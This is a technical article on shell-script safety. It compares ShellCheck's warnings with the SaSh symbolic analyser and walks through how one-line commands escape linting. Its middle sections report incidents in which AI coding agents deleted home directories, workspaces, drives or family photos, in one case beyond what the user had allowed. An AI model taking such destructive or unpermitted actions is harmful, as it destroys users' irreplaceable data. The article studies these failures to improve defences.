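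Neither the thesis nor the later article explains why SC2086 is missing from the ranking. An error in compiling the list seems the most likely reason. The ranking therefore can't support the claim that an unchecked `cd` is the most common problem in Bash scripts. The 80.9% may also exclude SC2086, in which case the true share of scripts with a warning in this collection was higher.

These percentages are for version 0.7.0 and may not hold for version 0.11.0. ShellCheck has since gained a data flow engine, which removed some SC2086 warnings, and other checks have changed too. The only way to get figures for version 0.11.0 is to run it on the same scripts.

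### What developers had to repair

Dong and colleagues also studied bugs that developers had found and fixed themselves. They searched the descriptions of changes for words such as "bug" and "fix", then randomly selected 200 changes, half from five large Bash projects and half from the general collection. Three people who knew Bash well examined each change independently, then discussed their disagreements. Some changes made several repairs, so the sample contained 214 repairs, 32 of which did not concern a bug in a Bash script.

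Of the remaining 182 bugs, 122 were mistakes in what the program was meant to do, such as requiring all of several conditions when one was enough, and three were syntax errors. The other 57 came from misusing Bash or a command, for example calling `rm` without `-r` on a directory. The examiners also asked whether ShellCheck could have caught these 57 bugs.

| Cause | Bugs | What ShellCheck could catch |
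|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 9 | most missing quotes, but fewer mix-ups of single and double quotes |
| Files and directories | 8 | none |
| Command options | 6 | very few |
| Permissions | 6 | none |
| Error handling | 6 | some, such as an unchecked `cd` |

The remaining 22 bugs fit none of these groups. Dong and colleagues do not give a total for how many of the 57 bugs ShellCheck could have found. The table suggests that the total is low, since missing quotes are the only common mistake that ShellCheck mostly catches, and quoting bugs of all kinds make up 5% of the 182.

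Most of the bugs with files and directories arose because a programmer assumed that something existed. For instance, a script that reads `/etc/myapp.conf` may work for its author but fail on a machine without that file. ShellCheck does not look at the disk, so it cannot find this kind of bug.

A linter could catch invalid command options by checking them against a list of valid ones, as Dong and colleagues recommend. But it couldn't detect that a programmer had chosen a valid option that does the wrong thing without information about what the programmer intended.

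Developers fixed some of the error-handling bugs by joining commands with `&&`, so that a later command runs only if the earlier ones succeed. They fixed others by adding `|| true`, so that a harmless failure no longer stops the script. These repairs have opposite effects, so a linter that recommended one of them everywhere would make some scripts worse.

Like the collection of documented bugs, this sample leaves out bugs that developers fixed while writing the script. A developer who runs ShellCheck at that stage adds the missing quotes at once, so no later change has "fix" in its description. The 5% is therefore the share of quoting bugs among those that got past whatever checks the developers used, and it doesn't measure how many bugs ShellCheck had already prevented.

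### What people mean by a false positive

A linter's accuracy depends on both how many bugs it misses and how often it warns for no good reason. The term "false positive" causes confusion because people use it for different complaints.

ShellCheck's warnings are sometimes wrong. For example, SC2154 can report that a variable is unassigned when the script sets it through `eval`.

More often, the warning describes the code correctly, but the danger cannot arise in the script. For example, ShellCheck reports SC2115 for `rm -rf "$dir"/*` even directly after `dir=build`.

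A developer may also not care about a real danger. A script in a throwaway container may delete the wrong directory if `cd` fails, but the container disappears a minute later.

Of these complaints, misfiring rules are the only ones ShellCheck's developers can fix without giving anything up. To avoid warning about impossible dangers, ShellCheck would have to analyse scripts more deeply or ignore some possible dangers. No analysis of a script can establish what the script's developer is willing to lose.

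Lazarek and colleagues use their own definition, counting a false positive when ShellCheck gives the same warning for the corrected program as for the faulty one. This happened with 7 of the 42 bugs ShellCheck found, or 17%. In one case, ShellCheck still gave the warning for the Steam script after it was corrected with a test for an empty variable.

The 42 cases include only warnings related to a documented bug, so they don't show that 17% of all ShellCheck warnings are false positives. ShellCheck probably gave many other warnings about the same 61 programs, especially with every optional check turned on, and the study does not report how many of those were useful.

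The measured false-positive rate also depends on how developers repaired each bug. Suppose that 1,000 scripts contain an `rm` line like Steam's, and that the variable can be empty in only 10 of them. ShellCheck reports SC2115 for all 1,000 lines, so 99% of its warnings are false positives. A study that starts with the 10 faulty scripts leaves out the other 990. If developers repair those 10 with `:?`, ShellCheck stops warning, and the study's false-positive rate is 0%. If they use an `if` test instead, ShellCheck still warns about all 10, and the rate is 100%.

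The repair to the MongoDB script presumably replaced `//` with `#`, which would remove what ShellCheck was warning about. If so, all seven repeated warnings came from the other 24 bugs, a rate of 29%.

Under the generous scoring, the same warning can also count as a hit in a faulty script and a false positive in the corrected one. This happens with general advice about `$?` when the corrected script still uses `$?`, even though the advice is no more wrong after the repair.

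ShellCheck gave no relevant warning before or after the repair for the 74 bugs it missed. Lazarek and colleagues rightly show these separately in their chart. Adding them to the 35 warnings that disappeared would give 109 correct results out of 116, but by that count a linter that never warned about anything would get all 116 right.

Lazarek and colleagues also had 119 scripts from Koala, a collection for testing shell software, that would have been more suitable for measuring false positives. They describe these scripts as correct, but used them only to time SaSh and did not report either tool's warnings on them. Their claim that SaSh has no false positives therefore rests only on the repaired programs. They also list 70 new bugs that SaSh found in open-source projects, but don't say how many of its warnings they rejected.

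A better estimate would need someone to judge a random sample of warnings from ordinary scripts in context. This would take time, because they would have to find out where each variable gets its value and where the script runs. Counting the comments that switch off warnings would be quicker, but you can't tell from a comment such as `disable=SC2115` why its author switched off the warning. Many developers also silence warnings without adding such a comment, as two projects show.

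### A variable that is never empty

`dim` is a script that maintainers of Linux graphics drivers use to manage their patches. In March 2017, Nikula (2017), in *[PATCH 5/8] dim*, proposed adding `:?` to several variables in it because ShellCheck had reported SC2115. In the message introducing the series of eight patches, Nikula (2017), in *[PATCH 0/8] dim*, wrote that they were meant to silence ShellCheck 0.4.4, which "complains more" than an earlier version.

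Another maintainer, Vetter (2017), replying in *[PATCH 5/8] dim*, preferred to silence the warning, writing that `dim` would fail in many places anyway if those variables were ever unset. Nikula agreed that the script already makes sure at the top that one of them, `DIM_PREFIX`, is not empty, but still preferred the safer version because `rm -Rf /*` is "such a huge failure mode".

Weinehall (2017), also in *[PATCH 5/8] dim*, suggested relying on `--preserve-root`, the option that makes `rm` refuse to delete the root directory. Nikula pointed out that this option does not help with `rm -rf /*`. When Weinehall asked how such a command could arise, Nikula answered that the script contained `rm -rf $foo/*`.

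Vetter has a point. If a script stops at the top when a variable is empty, a second check of that variable further down adds nothing today, and each extra `:?` makes the code a little harder to read. If ShellCheck often gives such warnings, developers may also start to ignore the ones that matter.

But the argument does not cover everything in the patch. Part of it concerns the output of a function called `rr_cache_dir`, which the script had been inserting directly into commands. Knowing that `DIM_PREFIX` has a value does not guarantee that this function always prints something. The patch stores the output in a variable first and then guards it:

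```
rerere=$(rr_cache_dir)
mkdir ${rerere:?} &> /dev/null || true
```

The patch adds twelve lines and removes four, which is little code for protecting a maintainer's files. Vetter still thought the warning "feels like noise" but accepted the change, because `dim` might one day have a command that takes input from the user. Vetter had just repaired a faulty default value elsewhere in the script. That repair seems to me the best argument for the guard, since a check at the top of a script protects only the variables someone remembered to include.

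The disagreement was only about this warning. In *dim+qf*, Vetter called SC2209, which reports a likely mix-up between a command's name and its output, "fairly reasonable" and changed the code. In August 2017, Nikula (2017), in *[maintainer-tools PATCH 0/4] dim*, introduced four more corrections for ShellCheck and told contributors not to submit changes to `dim` until they passed `make check`.

The project's responses to warnings did not always improve the code. Nikula got rid of SC2153, which reports a possible misspelling of a variable, by making a change to *dim* that he called "a bit artificial". He also knowingly left a warning about `grep` in place. A count of `disable` comments would include neither case.

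### Excluding a warning from a whole project

The swtpm developers, whose program imitates the security chip in many computers, use a broader method for their test scripts. They run ShellCheck with the option `-e` and a list of warnings to leave out. The list once had nine codes, including SC2115 and SC2164. Berger removed SC2164 when adding `|| exit 1` to the affected commands. SC2115 stayed on the list, along with warnings about harmless matters, such as a recommendation to count lines with `grep -c` instead of `wc`.

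It is easy to see why a project might exclude SC2164. About forty of the scripts that Berger changed contained the same line:

```
cd "$(dirname "$0")"
```

This changes to the directory that contains the script. It rarely fails, because the shell has just read the script from there. It also avoids the Steam bug, because `dirname` prints a dot (the current directory) when the script's name contains no slash. The developers therefore learn almost nothing from forty warnings about this line.

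Excluding SC2164 hid the warnings about the forty trivial cases, but it also hid more useful ones, such as those for two scripts that enter the directory of software they have just tried to download.

Removing a code from the list does not guarantee good repairs, either. One of Berger's changes produced this line:

```
ABSTESTDIR=$(cd "${TESTDIR}" &>/dev/null || exit 1;echo "${PWD}")
```

`exit 1` ends only the command substitution, not the script. Unless the script uses `set -e`, it continues with an empty `ABSTESTDIR`, and its next assignment sets the path for patches to `/patches`. Before the change, a failed `cd` would have set `ABSTESTDIR` to the wrong directory instead of leaving it empty. ShellCheck no longer reports SC2164, but the project still excludes SC2115, the check meant to catch empty variables in paths.

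An exclusion list is useful when a project starts running ShellCheck on years of old scripts, which may produce hundreds of warnings at once. If the project excludes the most frequent ones, it can enforce all the other checks immediately and shorten the list later, as Berger did. Developers of a test suite may also feel that their scripts delete only temporary files.

However, the list also applies to every future script. If someone later adds a test with an unguarded `rm -rf "$workdir/"*`, ShellCheck will not report it. A `disable` comment on a single line avoids this because ShellCheck keeps checking the rest of the project. For SC2115, though, adding `:?` is still better.

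## Why are one-line commands harder to lint than scripts?

Many shell commands are never part of a script. People type them at a prompt or paste them from a web page, and an AI agent may run hundreds of them during one task. Such a one-liner can delete as many files as a script can, but it gives a linter less to work with. Take the last line of this script:

```
#!/bin/bash
dir=build
rm -r $dir
```

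If a script sets `dir=build` and then runs `rm -r $dir`, ShellCheck does not warn about `$dir`, because it can determine that the value is `build`. If it receives only `rm -r $dir`, it reports that the variable is unquoted (SC2086), that nothing assigns it (SC2154), and that the target shell is unspecified (SC2148). But the command is just as safe as it was in the script if the user typed `dir=build` a moment earlier.

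### What a single line leaves out

ShellCheck reports error SC2148 when code doesn't specify a shell, then checks the code as Bash. Scripts normally specify the shell in their first line, but people rarely type `#!/bin/bash` before a one-line command. With its default settings, ShellCheck therefore returns exit status 1 even for `ls`. The option `-s bash` removes the error, and the findings below assume that the user has set it.

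Whether a variable keeps its value between commands depends on the harness, the software that passes an AI model's commands to a shell and returns the results. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the tool that the AI company offers to developers keeps one Bash session open, so variables carry over. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the current directory carries over but variables, functions and aliases do not, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify.

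Suppose an agent runs `dir=build` in one call and `rm -rf $dir/*` in the next. If the tool keeps shell variables between calls, the second command empties `build`. Claude Code doesn't keep them, so `$dir` is empty and `rm` starts deleting everything in the root directory. ShellCheck gives the same warnings for the second command in both cases. One of them, SC2154, warns that `dir` is used but never assigned, which is a false positive in the first case but correct in Claude Code.

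An earlier line can also contain the mistake that makes a later one dangerous. In *A shell script that deleted a database, and how ShellCheck could have helped*, Holen reduces the MongoDB backup script, whose author wrote comments with `//`, to three lines:

```
#!/bin/sh
DIR=/data/tmp    // The directory to delete
rm -rf $DIR/*    // Now delete it
```

ShellCheck reports SC1127 for the second line, which flags `//` as a possible attempt at a comment, and three other problems in the third. Only SC1127 points to why `DIR` is empty, and ShellCheck can't report it if it checks the `rm` line alone. Someone entering the lines at a prompt would at least see the shell's error, `//: Is a directory`, before the deletion.

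Functions cause a similar problem. Many people define their own commands in a startup file such as `.bashrc`:

```
empty() { rm -rf "$1"/*; }
```

If a script contains this function, ShellCheck reports SC2115 because `$1` could be empty. But if the user types `empty` at a prompt without a directory name, the linter receives only that word, without the function's definition, and reports nothing. The function then starts deleting from the root directory.

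An alias can make a command safer when a person types it than when a program runs it. Some users set `alias rm='rm -i'`, which makes `rm` ask before each deletion. Bash normally ignores aliases when it isn't running interactively, so `rm *` asks for confirmation at the user's prompt but not when another program passes the same text to Bash.

The current directory matters most for commands like `rm -rf *`. ShellCheck's only warning about that line is SC2035, which concerns file names that begin with a dash. Even the harness's record of the current directory can be wrong. *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that asked to run `pwd` in a project's `backend` directory. The command ran in the project's main directory instead, although Cursor's session data later listed `backend` as the current directory. If the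 command had been `rm -rf *`, it would have deleted nearly the whole project.

### Commands that run in Zsh

On a Mac, a coding agent's commands typically run in Zsh, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* points out. ShellCheck does not support Zsh. If a script's first line names Zsh, ShellCheck reports SC1071 and checks nothing else. A one-liner has no such line, so ShellCheck checks it as Bash without warning that the results may not apply.

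The table compares the two shells in their default settings. The variable `name` and the file `name.txt` both contain `old logs`, and `dir` is empty.

| Command | In Bash | In Zsh | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r $name` | deletes `old` and `logs` | deletes `old logs` | SC2086 |
| `rm -r $(cat name.txt)` | deletes `old` and `logs` | deletes `old` and `logs` | SC2046 |
| `rm -rf $dir/*` | deletes from the root directory | deletes from the root directory | SC2115 |
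| `rm -rf build/*`, with no match | `rm` runs and deletes nothing | error, `rm` does not run | none |

Zsh does not split an unquoted variable at spaces or expand wildcards in its value, so SC2086 is mostly a false positive there. Adding quotes is still harmless and protects the command if someone later copies it into a Bash script. Zsh does split the output of a command substitution, so SC2046 remains correct.

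In an interactive session, Zsh prompts for confirmation before running `rm *` or `rm build/*`, even with `-f`. It normally doesn't prompt when an agent passes it the command, because that session isn't interactive.

### Correct commands with the wrong target

Most of ShellCheck's warnings about deletion concern a variable with an unexpected value or a `cd` that may fail. A one-liner often contains neither, because whoever writes it already has a particular directory in mind and can simply name it:

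```
rm -rf ~/photos
```

This command is right for someone who has moved their photos elsewhere, but it destroys the photos of someone who meant to delete `~/photos-old`. The text is the same in both cases and contains no coding mistake for a linter to find. ShellCheck does warn about deleting some system directories (SC2114).

Seven of the 61 programs that Lazarek and colleagues collected are one line long. One is `find / -mtime +1 -exec rm {} \;`, which a user ran by accident. It tries to delete every file on the system that has not changed for two days. Another is `sudo rm -rf --no-preserve-root /`. Neither command is likely to trigger ShellCheck's SC2114 warning, which does not cover `find` and probably misses `rm` after `sudo`.

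AI agents make this kind of mistake too. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reports losing personal documents on a Mac in August 2025, with no Time Machine backup. The command deletes the user's home directory, and ShellCheck has no warning for it.

In early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. He recovered them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Docker sells software that isolates agents from the rest of a computer, so it has an interest in publicising such incidents. A linter could hardly have prevented the deletion, since it would have had no record of what Davidov had allowed.

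### Five accidents with Claude Code

Six of the programs in the collection come from Claude Code, and none is longer than four lines. Five of them delete files. Lazarek and colleagues do not list what ShellCheck reported for individual programs, so the table's findings are derived from ShellCheck's rules. The issue numbers refer to Claude Code's bug tracker on GitHub.

| Source | What the agent ran | Relevant finding |
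|---|---|---|
| Reddit, December 2025 | `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | none |
| Issue 12637 | `rm -rf ~` | none |
| Issue 24787 | `mkdir -p`, later a deletion of the same directory | none |
| Issue 17410 | a failed `cd`, then `rm -rf *` | SC2164, depending on the form |
| Issue 24319 | `rm -rf` followed by a line break | none |

The Reddit user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository. The first three directories fit that request, but the fourth argument, `~/`, is the user's home directory. Docker considers several explanations, such as a pattern from the model's training data, but nobody outside Anthropic can say why the model added it. The user lost documents, all application settings, and the stored passwords that Claude Code needed to log in.

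Docker explains that, in the incident reported in issue 12637, Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory literally named `~`. When it tried to remove that directory with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the unquoted `~` with the path of the home directory. `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted the intended directory, because the shell expands `~` only at the beginning of a word.

A linter would have been more likely to catch the mistake in the earlier command, which created a directory literally named `~`. A common way to make this mistake is `mkdir -p "~/projects"`, where the quotes keep the shell from expanding `~`. ShellCheck reports this as SC2088. If Claude Code created the directory another way, such as through a Python program, ShellCheck would not have caught that mistake either.

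ShellCheck could easily catch the `rm` commands in both accidents, and the one from Cursor, by adding `~` to the list for SC2114. Hardly anyone deletes their own home directory on purpose, so the change should cause few false positives.

Issue 24787 is harder to catch. According to its title, the agent ran `mkdir -p` and then, while undoing its work, removed the directory without checking what was in it. A sequence like this would have that effect:

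```
mkdir -p export
cp report.txt export/
rm -rf export
```

If `export` already exists and contains other files, `mkdir -p` still succeeds, and the last command deletes those files along with the copy. In the actual case, the agent deleted the only copy of a file. The three lines are correct if `export` is new, but their text doesn't show whether it is. Running `rm export/report.txt` and then `rmdir export` is safer, because `rmdir` only removes empty directories.

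Issue 17410 is the one accident for which ShellCheck has a suitable rule. Whether the rule applies depends on how the agent sends the commands:

- For `cd build; rm -rf *`, ShellCheck reports SC2164.
- For `cd build && rm -rf *`, it does not, and a failed `cd` does no harm.
- If the agent sends `cd build` in one call and `rm -rf *` in the next, SC2164 appears for the first call only.

When an agent sends each command in a separate call, ShellCheck gives the warning for every plain `cd`, although most are not followed by a deletion. For the dangerous command itself, ShellCheck reports only SC2035.

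The title of issue 17410 gives "pwd state corruption" after an interrupted command as the cause, which suggests the tool's record of the current directory was wrong. If so, the agent may have had good reason to rely on `cd` working.

The sixth program overwrites a file because of a typing error. The title of its bug report mentions a file called `nul`. On Windows, `nul` is a device that discards output, but in Bash `> nul` writes to an ordinary file.

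### When the shell runs different text

A linter's findings apply only to the text it receives. In issue 24319, the harness reportedly treated line breaks as spaces. Suppose an agent wants to delete `.next`, where the web framework Next.js keeps its cache, and then list the source files:

```
rm -rf .next
ls src
```

Replacing the line break between `rm -rf .next` and `ls src` with a space produces `rm -rf .next ls src`, which deletes the source files. ShellCheck doesn't warn about deletion in the original two lines. It doesn't warn about it in the joined line either, because that is a valid command to delete `.next`, `ls` and `src`.

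Other programs between the agent and the shell can change a command. Anthropic lists a fixed bug in which Claude Code's Bash tool altered exclamation marks in commands with a pipe. According to a bug report copied by Good First Issue, `rtk`, a program that can rewrite Claude Code's commands before they run, rewrote at most the first line of a multi-line command. A linter that checks a command before such a step may approve text that the shell never runs.

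The risk grows when one shell starts another, because each shell processes the quotation marks. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user describes an agent that tried to remove an empty folder from the desktop. It passed `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking, to the Windows command interpreter inside two layers of quotes. The path was apparently lost, and `rmdir` ran on the whole drive. The command produced about 95 KB of output, including many "access denied" errors, which deleting an empty folder would not explain.

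*Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* reports something similar for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its command went through PowerShell and then the Windows command interpreter, and it seems to have deleted the entire workspace instead of a small temporary folder. The user inferred the cause, partly because the command was still running after about 14 seconds. ShellCheck doesn't support either shell.

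The same thing can happen entirely in Linux shells. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes an accident from July 2026 in which Claude Code was supposed to clear a web application's cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. In shortened form, the command was this:

```
find app/tmp -type d -name "*ache*" \
  -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;
```

`find` is meant to start a second shell for each cache directory and pass it the directory's name as `$1`. But the text after `-c` is in double quotes, so the first shell replaces `$1` before `find` starts. Outside a script or function, `$1` normally has no value, so the second shell receives `rm -rf ""/*` and starts deleting from the root directory. Single quotes would have prevented the first shell from replacing `$1`.

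The command ran on a Windows computer with a Linux system inside it. Linux could access the Windows drives under `/mnt`, so the deletion reached them too. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, relies on the user's own report, but the explanation of the command is consistent with how shells treat double quotes.

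ShellCheck probably has no relevant warning for this line. SC2115 doesn't apply because the `rm` is inside a string, which ShellCheck treats as an argument of `find`. SC2154 doesn't cover `$1` because a script normally receives that value from its user. A linter made for one-liners could assume that `$1` is empty and warn whenever the first shell would expand it.

### Advice for commands that people paste

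Instructions on web pages often contain placeholders, as in `openjdk-<VERSION>-jdk`. Holen warns in *`${var?}` and `&&`* that the shell treats the angle brackets as redirections. If someone forgets to replace the placeholder, the shell tries to read a file called `VERSION` and write to one called `-jdk`. In his more worrying example, `grep <alias name> ~/.bashrc`, the shell empties the user's startup file before `grep` runs if the current directory contains a file called `alias`.

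Holen recommends writing `${VERSION?}` instead, so that the command stops if the reader forgets to set a value. This does not help if a variable with that name already exists. `:?` is the better choice for a path that `rm` will delete.

His other tip is to join consecutive commands with `&&`. The shell then stops if one fails, and it reads all of them before starting the first, which matters when a command asks for input. In one of his examples, a reader pastes two `sudo` commands on separate lines. The first asks for a password, and `sudo` reads the second command as the password. When the reader then enters the real password, only the first command runs, and nothing shows that the second was skipped.

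`&&` is also a better repair for an unchecked `cd` than the `|| exit` that ShellCheck suggests for scripts. At a prompt, `exit` closes the user's session. A pasted command that empties a project's `build` directory could look like this:

```
cd "${PROJECT:?}/build" &&
rm -rf ./*
```

If `PROJECT` is empty, the shell runs neither command. Without the `&&`, an interactive shell would report the error for the first line and then run `rm` in the user's current directory.

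## Which dangers depend on the state of the machine, and can deeper analysis find them?

A command can pass every check in a linter and still destroy files because of what the disk or environment contains when it runs. A two-line example is enough to show this for each of five facts that the script's text doesn't specify.

### Five facts outside the text

A script inherits environment variables from whatever program started it:

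```
cd "${BUILD_DIR:-build}" || exit
rm -rf ./*
```

Suppose a script empties the directory `${BUILD_DIR:-build}`, which expands to the value of `BUILD_DIR`, or to `build` if the variable is unset or empty. On the author's machine nothing sets `BUILD_DIR`, so the script empties `build`. If a colleague's startup file exports `BUILD_DIR=/home/bob/work` for another program, the script empties that directory instead. A linter cannot read the colleague's environment in advance. By design, ShellCheck also doesn't try to work out values that a script sets only at run time, such as those it loads from a settings file named after the current date.

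A glob depends on which files exist at that moment:

```
cd reports || exit
rm -f draft*
```

This week the pattern matches `draft1.txt` and `draft2.txt`. If someone saves `drafting-rules.txt` in the same directory next week, the script deletes that too.

The effect of `mv` depends on its destination:

```
mv january.csv archive
mv february.csv archive
```

If `archive` is a directory, both files end up inside it. If `archive` doesn't exist, the first line renames `january.csv` to `archive`, and the second replaces it with February's data. Adding a trailing slash (`archive/`) prevents this, because `mv` then fails if the directory doesn't exist.

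A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and a path that goes through it leads to the other place:

```
mkdir -p cache
rm -rf cache/*
```

Suppose an administrator ran out of space and replaced `cache` with a link to `/mnt/shared`, a larger disk that other programs also use. `mkdir -p` succeeds because the link leads to a directory, and `rm` deletes the other programs' files. `rm -rf cache` would have removed only the link.

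The last fact is what an external program does:

```
latest=$(./latest-backup)
find backups -type f ! -name "$latest" -delete
```

These lines are meant to delete every backup except the newest. They work if `latest-backup` prints a file name such as `monday.tar`. If it prints `backups/monday.tar`, they delete the newest backup too, because `-name` compares only the last part of a path, so a pattern containing a slash never matches.

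None of these ten lines triggers a ShellCheck warning about data loss, which is reasonable because all of them are correct on most machines.

### Simulating a script with unknown values

A program that analyses a script in advance can't look these facts up, but it can work out what would happen in different cases. Symbolic execution does this by simulating a program with unknown values in place of real ones, to find which values lead to a bad outcome. SaSh is the strongest attempt so far to apply this method to shell scripts. It found 115 of the 116 documented bugs, while ShellCheck found 42.

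SaSh grew out of a proposal in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems. Three members of the team had argued for the opposite approach at the same workshop in 2021. They considered the shell too changeable to analyse in advance and wanted to analyse scripts while they run.

The proposal includes this repair of the Steam script:

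```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then
  rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*
fi
```

`realpath` prints the full path of a file or directory after following any links. If `STEAMROOT` is empty, it prints `/`, the test fails, and `rm` does not run. If the author types `=` instead of `!=`, the script runs `rm` only when the target is the root directory. ShellCheck 0.10.0 did not recognise the first version as safe or the second as certain to go wrong. To tell them apart, an analyser has to work out what the test implies about the value of `STEAMROOT`.

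### How SaSh analyses the Steam script

The original script has no such test. Its two important lines are 342 lines apart:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Lazarek and colleagues describe how SaSh parses the script and gives standard environment variables such as `HOME` and `PWD` unknown values. SaSh also sets up a model of the filesystem and never touches the real disk. The model is a list of paths, each marked as a file, a directory, deleted or unknown.

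In the first line, SaSh treats `${0%/*}` as an unknown string because its value depends on how the user starts the script. `cd` may therefore succeed or fail. Since `&&` makes the next command depend on the result, SaSh copies its record of the script's state and follows both possibilities. If `cd` succeeds, its argument must be a directory, `echo` prints the new current directory, and `STEAMROOT` equals `PWD`. If `cd` fails, `echo` does not run and `STEAMROOT` is empty.

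When SaSh reaches the `rm` line, it can't determine from the script what `rm` does, because `rm` is a separate program. SaSh therefore comes with specifications, which are short formal descriptions of what a command requires and what it changes. In the specification for `rm -r`, a successful run deletes every path in the arguments. SaSh marks these paths as deleted in its model and applies a rule that no script may delete a critical path, such as `/` or `/home`.

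A solver then determines whether there is a bug. Solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Here, *C* stands for the conditions that SaSh has collected on one route through the script, and *R* stands for the rule about critical paths. An analyser could use the solver to check either of two things.

| Question | `cd` failed, so `STEAMROOT` is empty | `cd` succeeded, so `STEAMROOT` equals `PWD` |
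|---|---|---|
| Can *C* be true and *R* false? | yes | yes, for example if `PWD` is `/` |
| Can *C* and *R* both be true? | no | yes, for example if `PWD` is `/opt/steam` |

An analyser using the first question would report both routes, along with almost any other `rm` command with a variable in it. SaSh uses the second question and reports a bug when the answer is no. For the Steam script, it took 4.8 seconds to report that line 359 deletes `/*` because `STEAMROOT` is empty. SaSh doesn't give this warning once an `if` ensures that `STEAMROOT` is not empty.

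SaSh would probably still warn about the `realpath` repair. It replaces the result of a command substitution with a new unknown value when it can't predict the output of a command inside. Unless someone has written a specification that connects `realpath`'s output to its argument, SaSh can't tell that the test restricts the value of `STEAMROOT`.

### Why SaSh assumes that most commands succeed

Nearly every shell command can fail, and some can fail in several ways. `rm a b c` may delete any combination of the three files, so it has eight possible outcomes. Even if each command could only succeed or fail as a whole, a script with twenty commands would have more than a million possible combinations of successes and failures.

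SaSh therefore makes what Lazarek and colleagues call an optimistic assumption. It treats each command as succeeding or failing completely, and considers a failure only where the script itself distinguishes the two cases, for instance with `&&`, `||` or `if`. It also looks for damage that would happen in an otherwise favourable environment. Almost every script can do harm in some environment. For example, someone could start the Steam script so that `STEAMROOT` becomes `/home`. An analyser that warned about every such possibility would flag nearly every part of every program, and its users would soon stop reading the warnings.

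But the assumption rules out one of the most familiar accidents:

```
cd build
rm -rf *
```

Nothing here checks whether `cd` succeeded, so SaSh probably assumes that it did and gives no warning. ShellCheck reports SC2164, which is a good reason to run it as well as SaSh. SaSh did find a failed `cd` before `rm -rf *` in one of the Claude Code accidents, presumably because that command contained an operator such as `&&`, which checks the result. By the same reasoning, SaSh probably misses a script that copies photos to a full disk and deletes the originals on the next line, as ShellCheck does.

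Even with this assumption, a long script has too many routes to follow them all. The Steam script has 83 branching points between the two lines. If each doubled the number of routes, there would be 2⁸³, or about 10²⁵. SaSh merges routes that lead to the same state in its model. It also makes a quick first pass that follows only the side of each branch with more potentially destructive commands.

Lazarek and colleagues measured what these methods contribute:

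| Version of SaSh | Bugs found within one second | Bugs found with more time |
|---|---|---|
| without the optimistic assumption or the other shortcuts | 82 | 97 |
| with the assumption, but no first pass | 98 | 111 |
| complete | 97 | 115 |

The first pass takes up to a third of the available time, which may be why the complete version finds one fewer bug in the first second. The first pass is more useful in long scripts. In an old version of `debootstrap`, which installs a basic Debian system, a missing argument makes the script delete the current directory. The script processes its options in a loop with twenty branches before it reaches the dangerous `rm`. SaSh found this bug in 30 seconds with the first pass, but did not find it in an hour without it.

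### What SaSh does with the five facts

| Fact | Treatment in SaSh |
|---|---|
| value of an environment variable | unknown text |
| files that a glob matches | one or more unknown names |
| destination of `mv` | file, directory, deleted or unknown |
| target of a symbolic link | not in the model |
| effect of an external program | a specification, or no effect if there is none |

For unknown text, SaSh records only a fixed beginning, a fixed end, and how many words the text might split into. This is enough to find mistakes like the one in Apple's iTunes updater, which wiped users' drives in 2001. In `rm -rf $1/usr`, the fixed end is `/usr`, and the argument may split into more than one word. If `$1` ends with a space, the shell passes `/usr` to `rm` as a separate path.

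SaSh's handling of `mv` is the best example of what it adds. Its model also records whether the script has read each file. Overwriting a file that nothing has read may lose data, so SaSh can detect the problem with `january.csv` and `february.csv` without knowing whether `archive` is a directory. In a documented bug of the same kind, a user had passed a list of files to `mv` one at a time, all with the same destination. SaSh simulated three of these moves and warned that data would be lost if the destination was not already a directory. ShellCheck has no check for this. A user who gets SaSh's warning can look at the disk to see whether the destination is a directory.

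But reading a file is only a rough sign that it is safe to delete. Under SaSh's specifications, `cat notes.txt` counts as reading the file even if its contents only appear on the screen, so SaSh doesn't flag a later `rm notes.txt`.

The model also has no hierarchy, so it treats a directory and the files inside it as unrelated paths. The 2025 proposal by Lazarek and colleagues has an example for which this matters:

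```
rm -r "$1"
cat "$1/config"
```

The second line always fails, because the first has deleted the directory that should contain `config`. An analyser with a flat list of paths seems unable to detect this, since deleting `$1` does not change the entry for `$1/config`. Narsipur's *Statically Analyzing Shell Scripts and Their Effects in Context* describes an earlier prototype, Shseer, that tracks which directory contains which file. It can also follow a recursive copy, so that whatever it later infers about the original also applies to the copy. SaSh gives up this precision to run faster.

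SaSh relies on people who know an external command well to write its specification by hand, and so far it covers only a small set of commands. It handles `sudo rm` correctly because its specification for `sudo` refers to the command that follows. But if a script calls `./clean-old-orders`, and that program deletes a database, SaSh treats the call as having no effect. Shseer does the same by default, although a setting makes it discard everything it has inferred about the filesystem after an unknown command. That is safer, but most scripts call some unknown program, and after that Shseer would have very little information left.

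The proposal describes a way to produce specifications automatically. A language model reads a command's manual to work out which options the command accepts. Another program then runs the command with many combinations of these options in a protected environment and records what happens to the files. The second step matters because a manual can be wrong or incomplete. SaSh doesn't use this method yet.

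SaSh doesn't fully simulate some shell features. It simulates background commands as if the script waited for them, so it can't detect that `rm` might delete photos while `cp` is still copying them. It ignores `trap`, which scripts often use to delete temporary files when they exit. It follows `eval` only if the text to run is already known.

### How strong is the evidence for SaSh?

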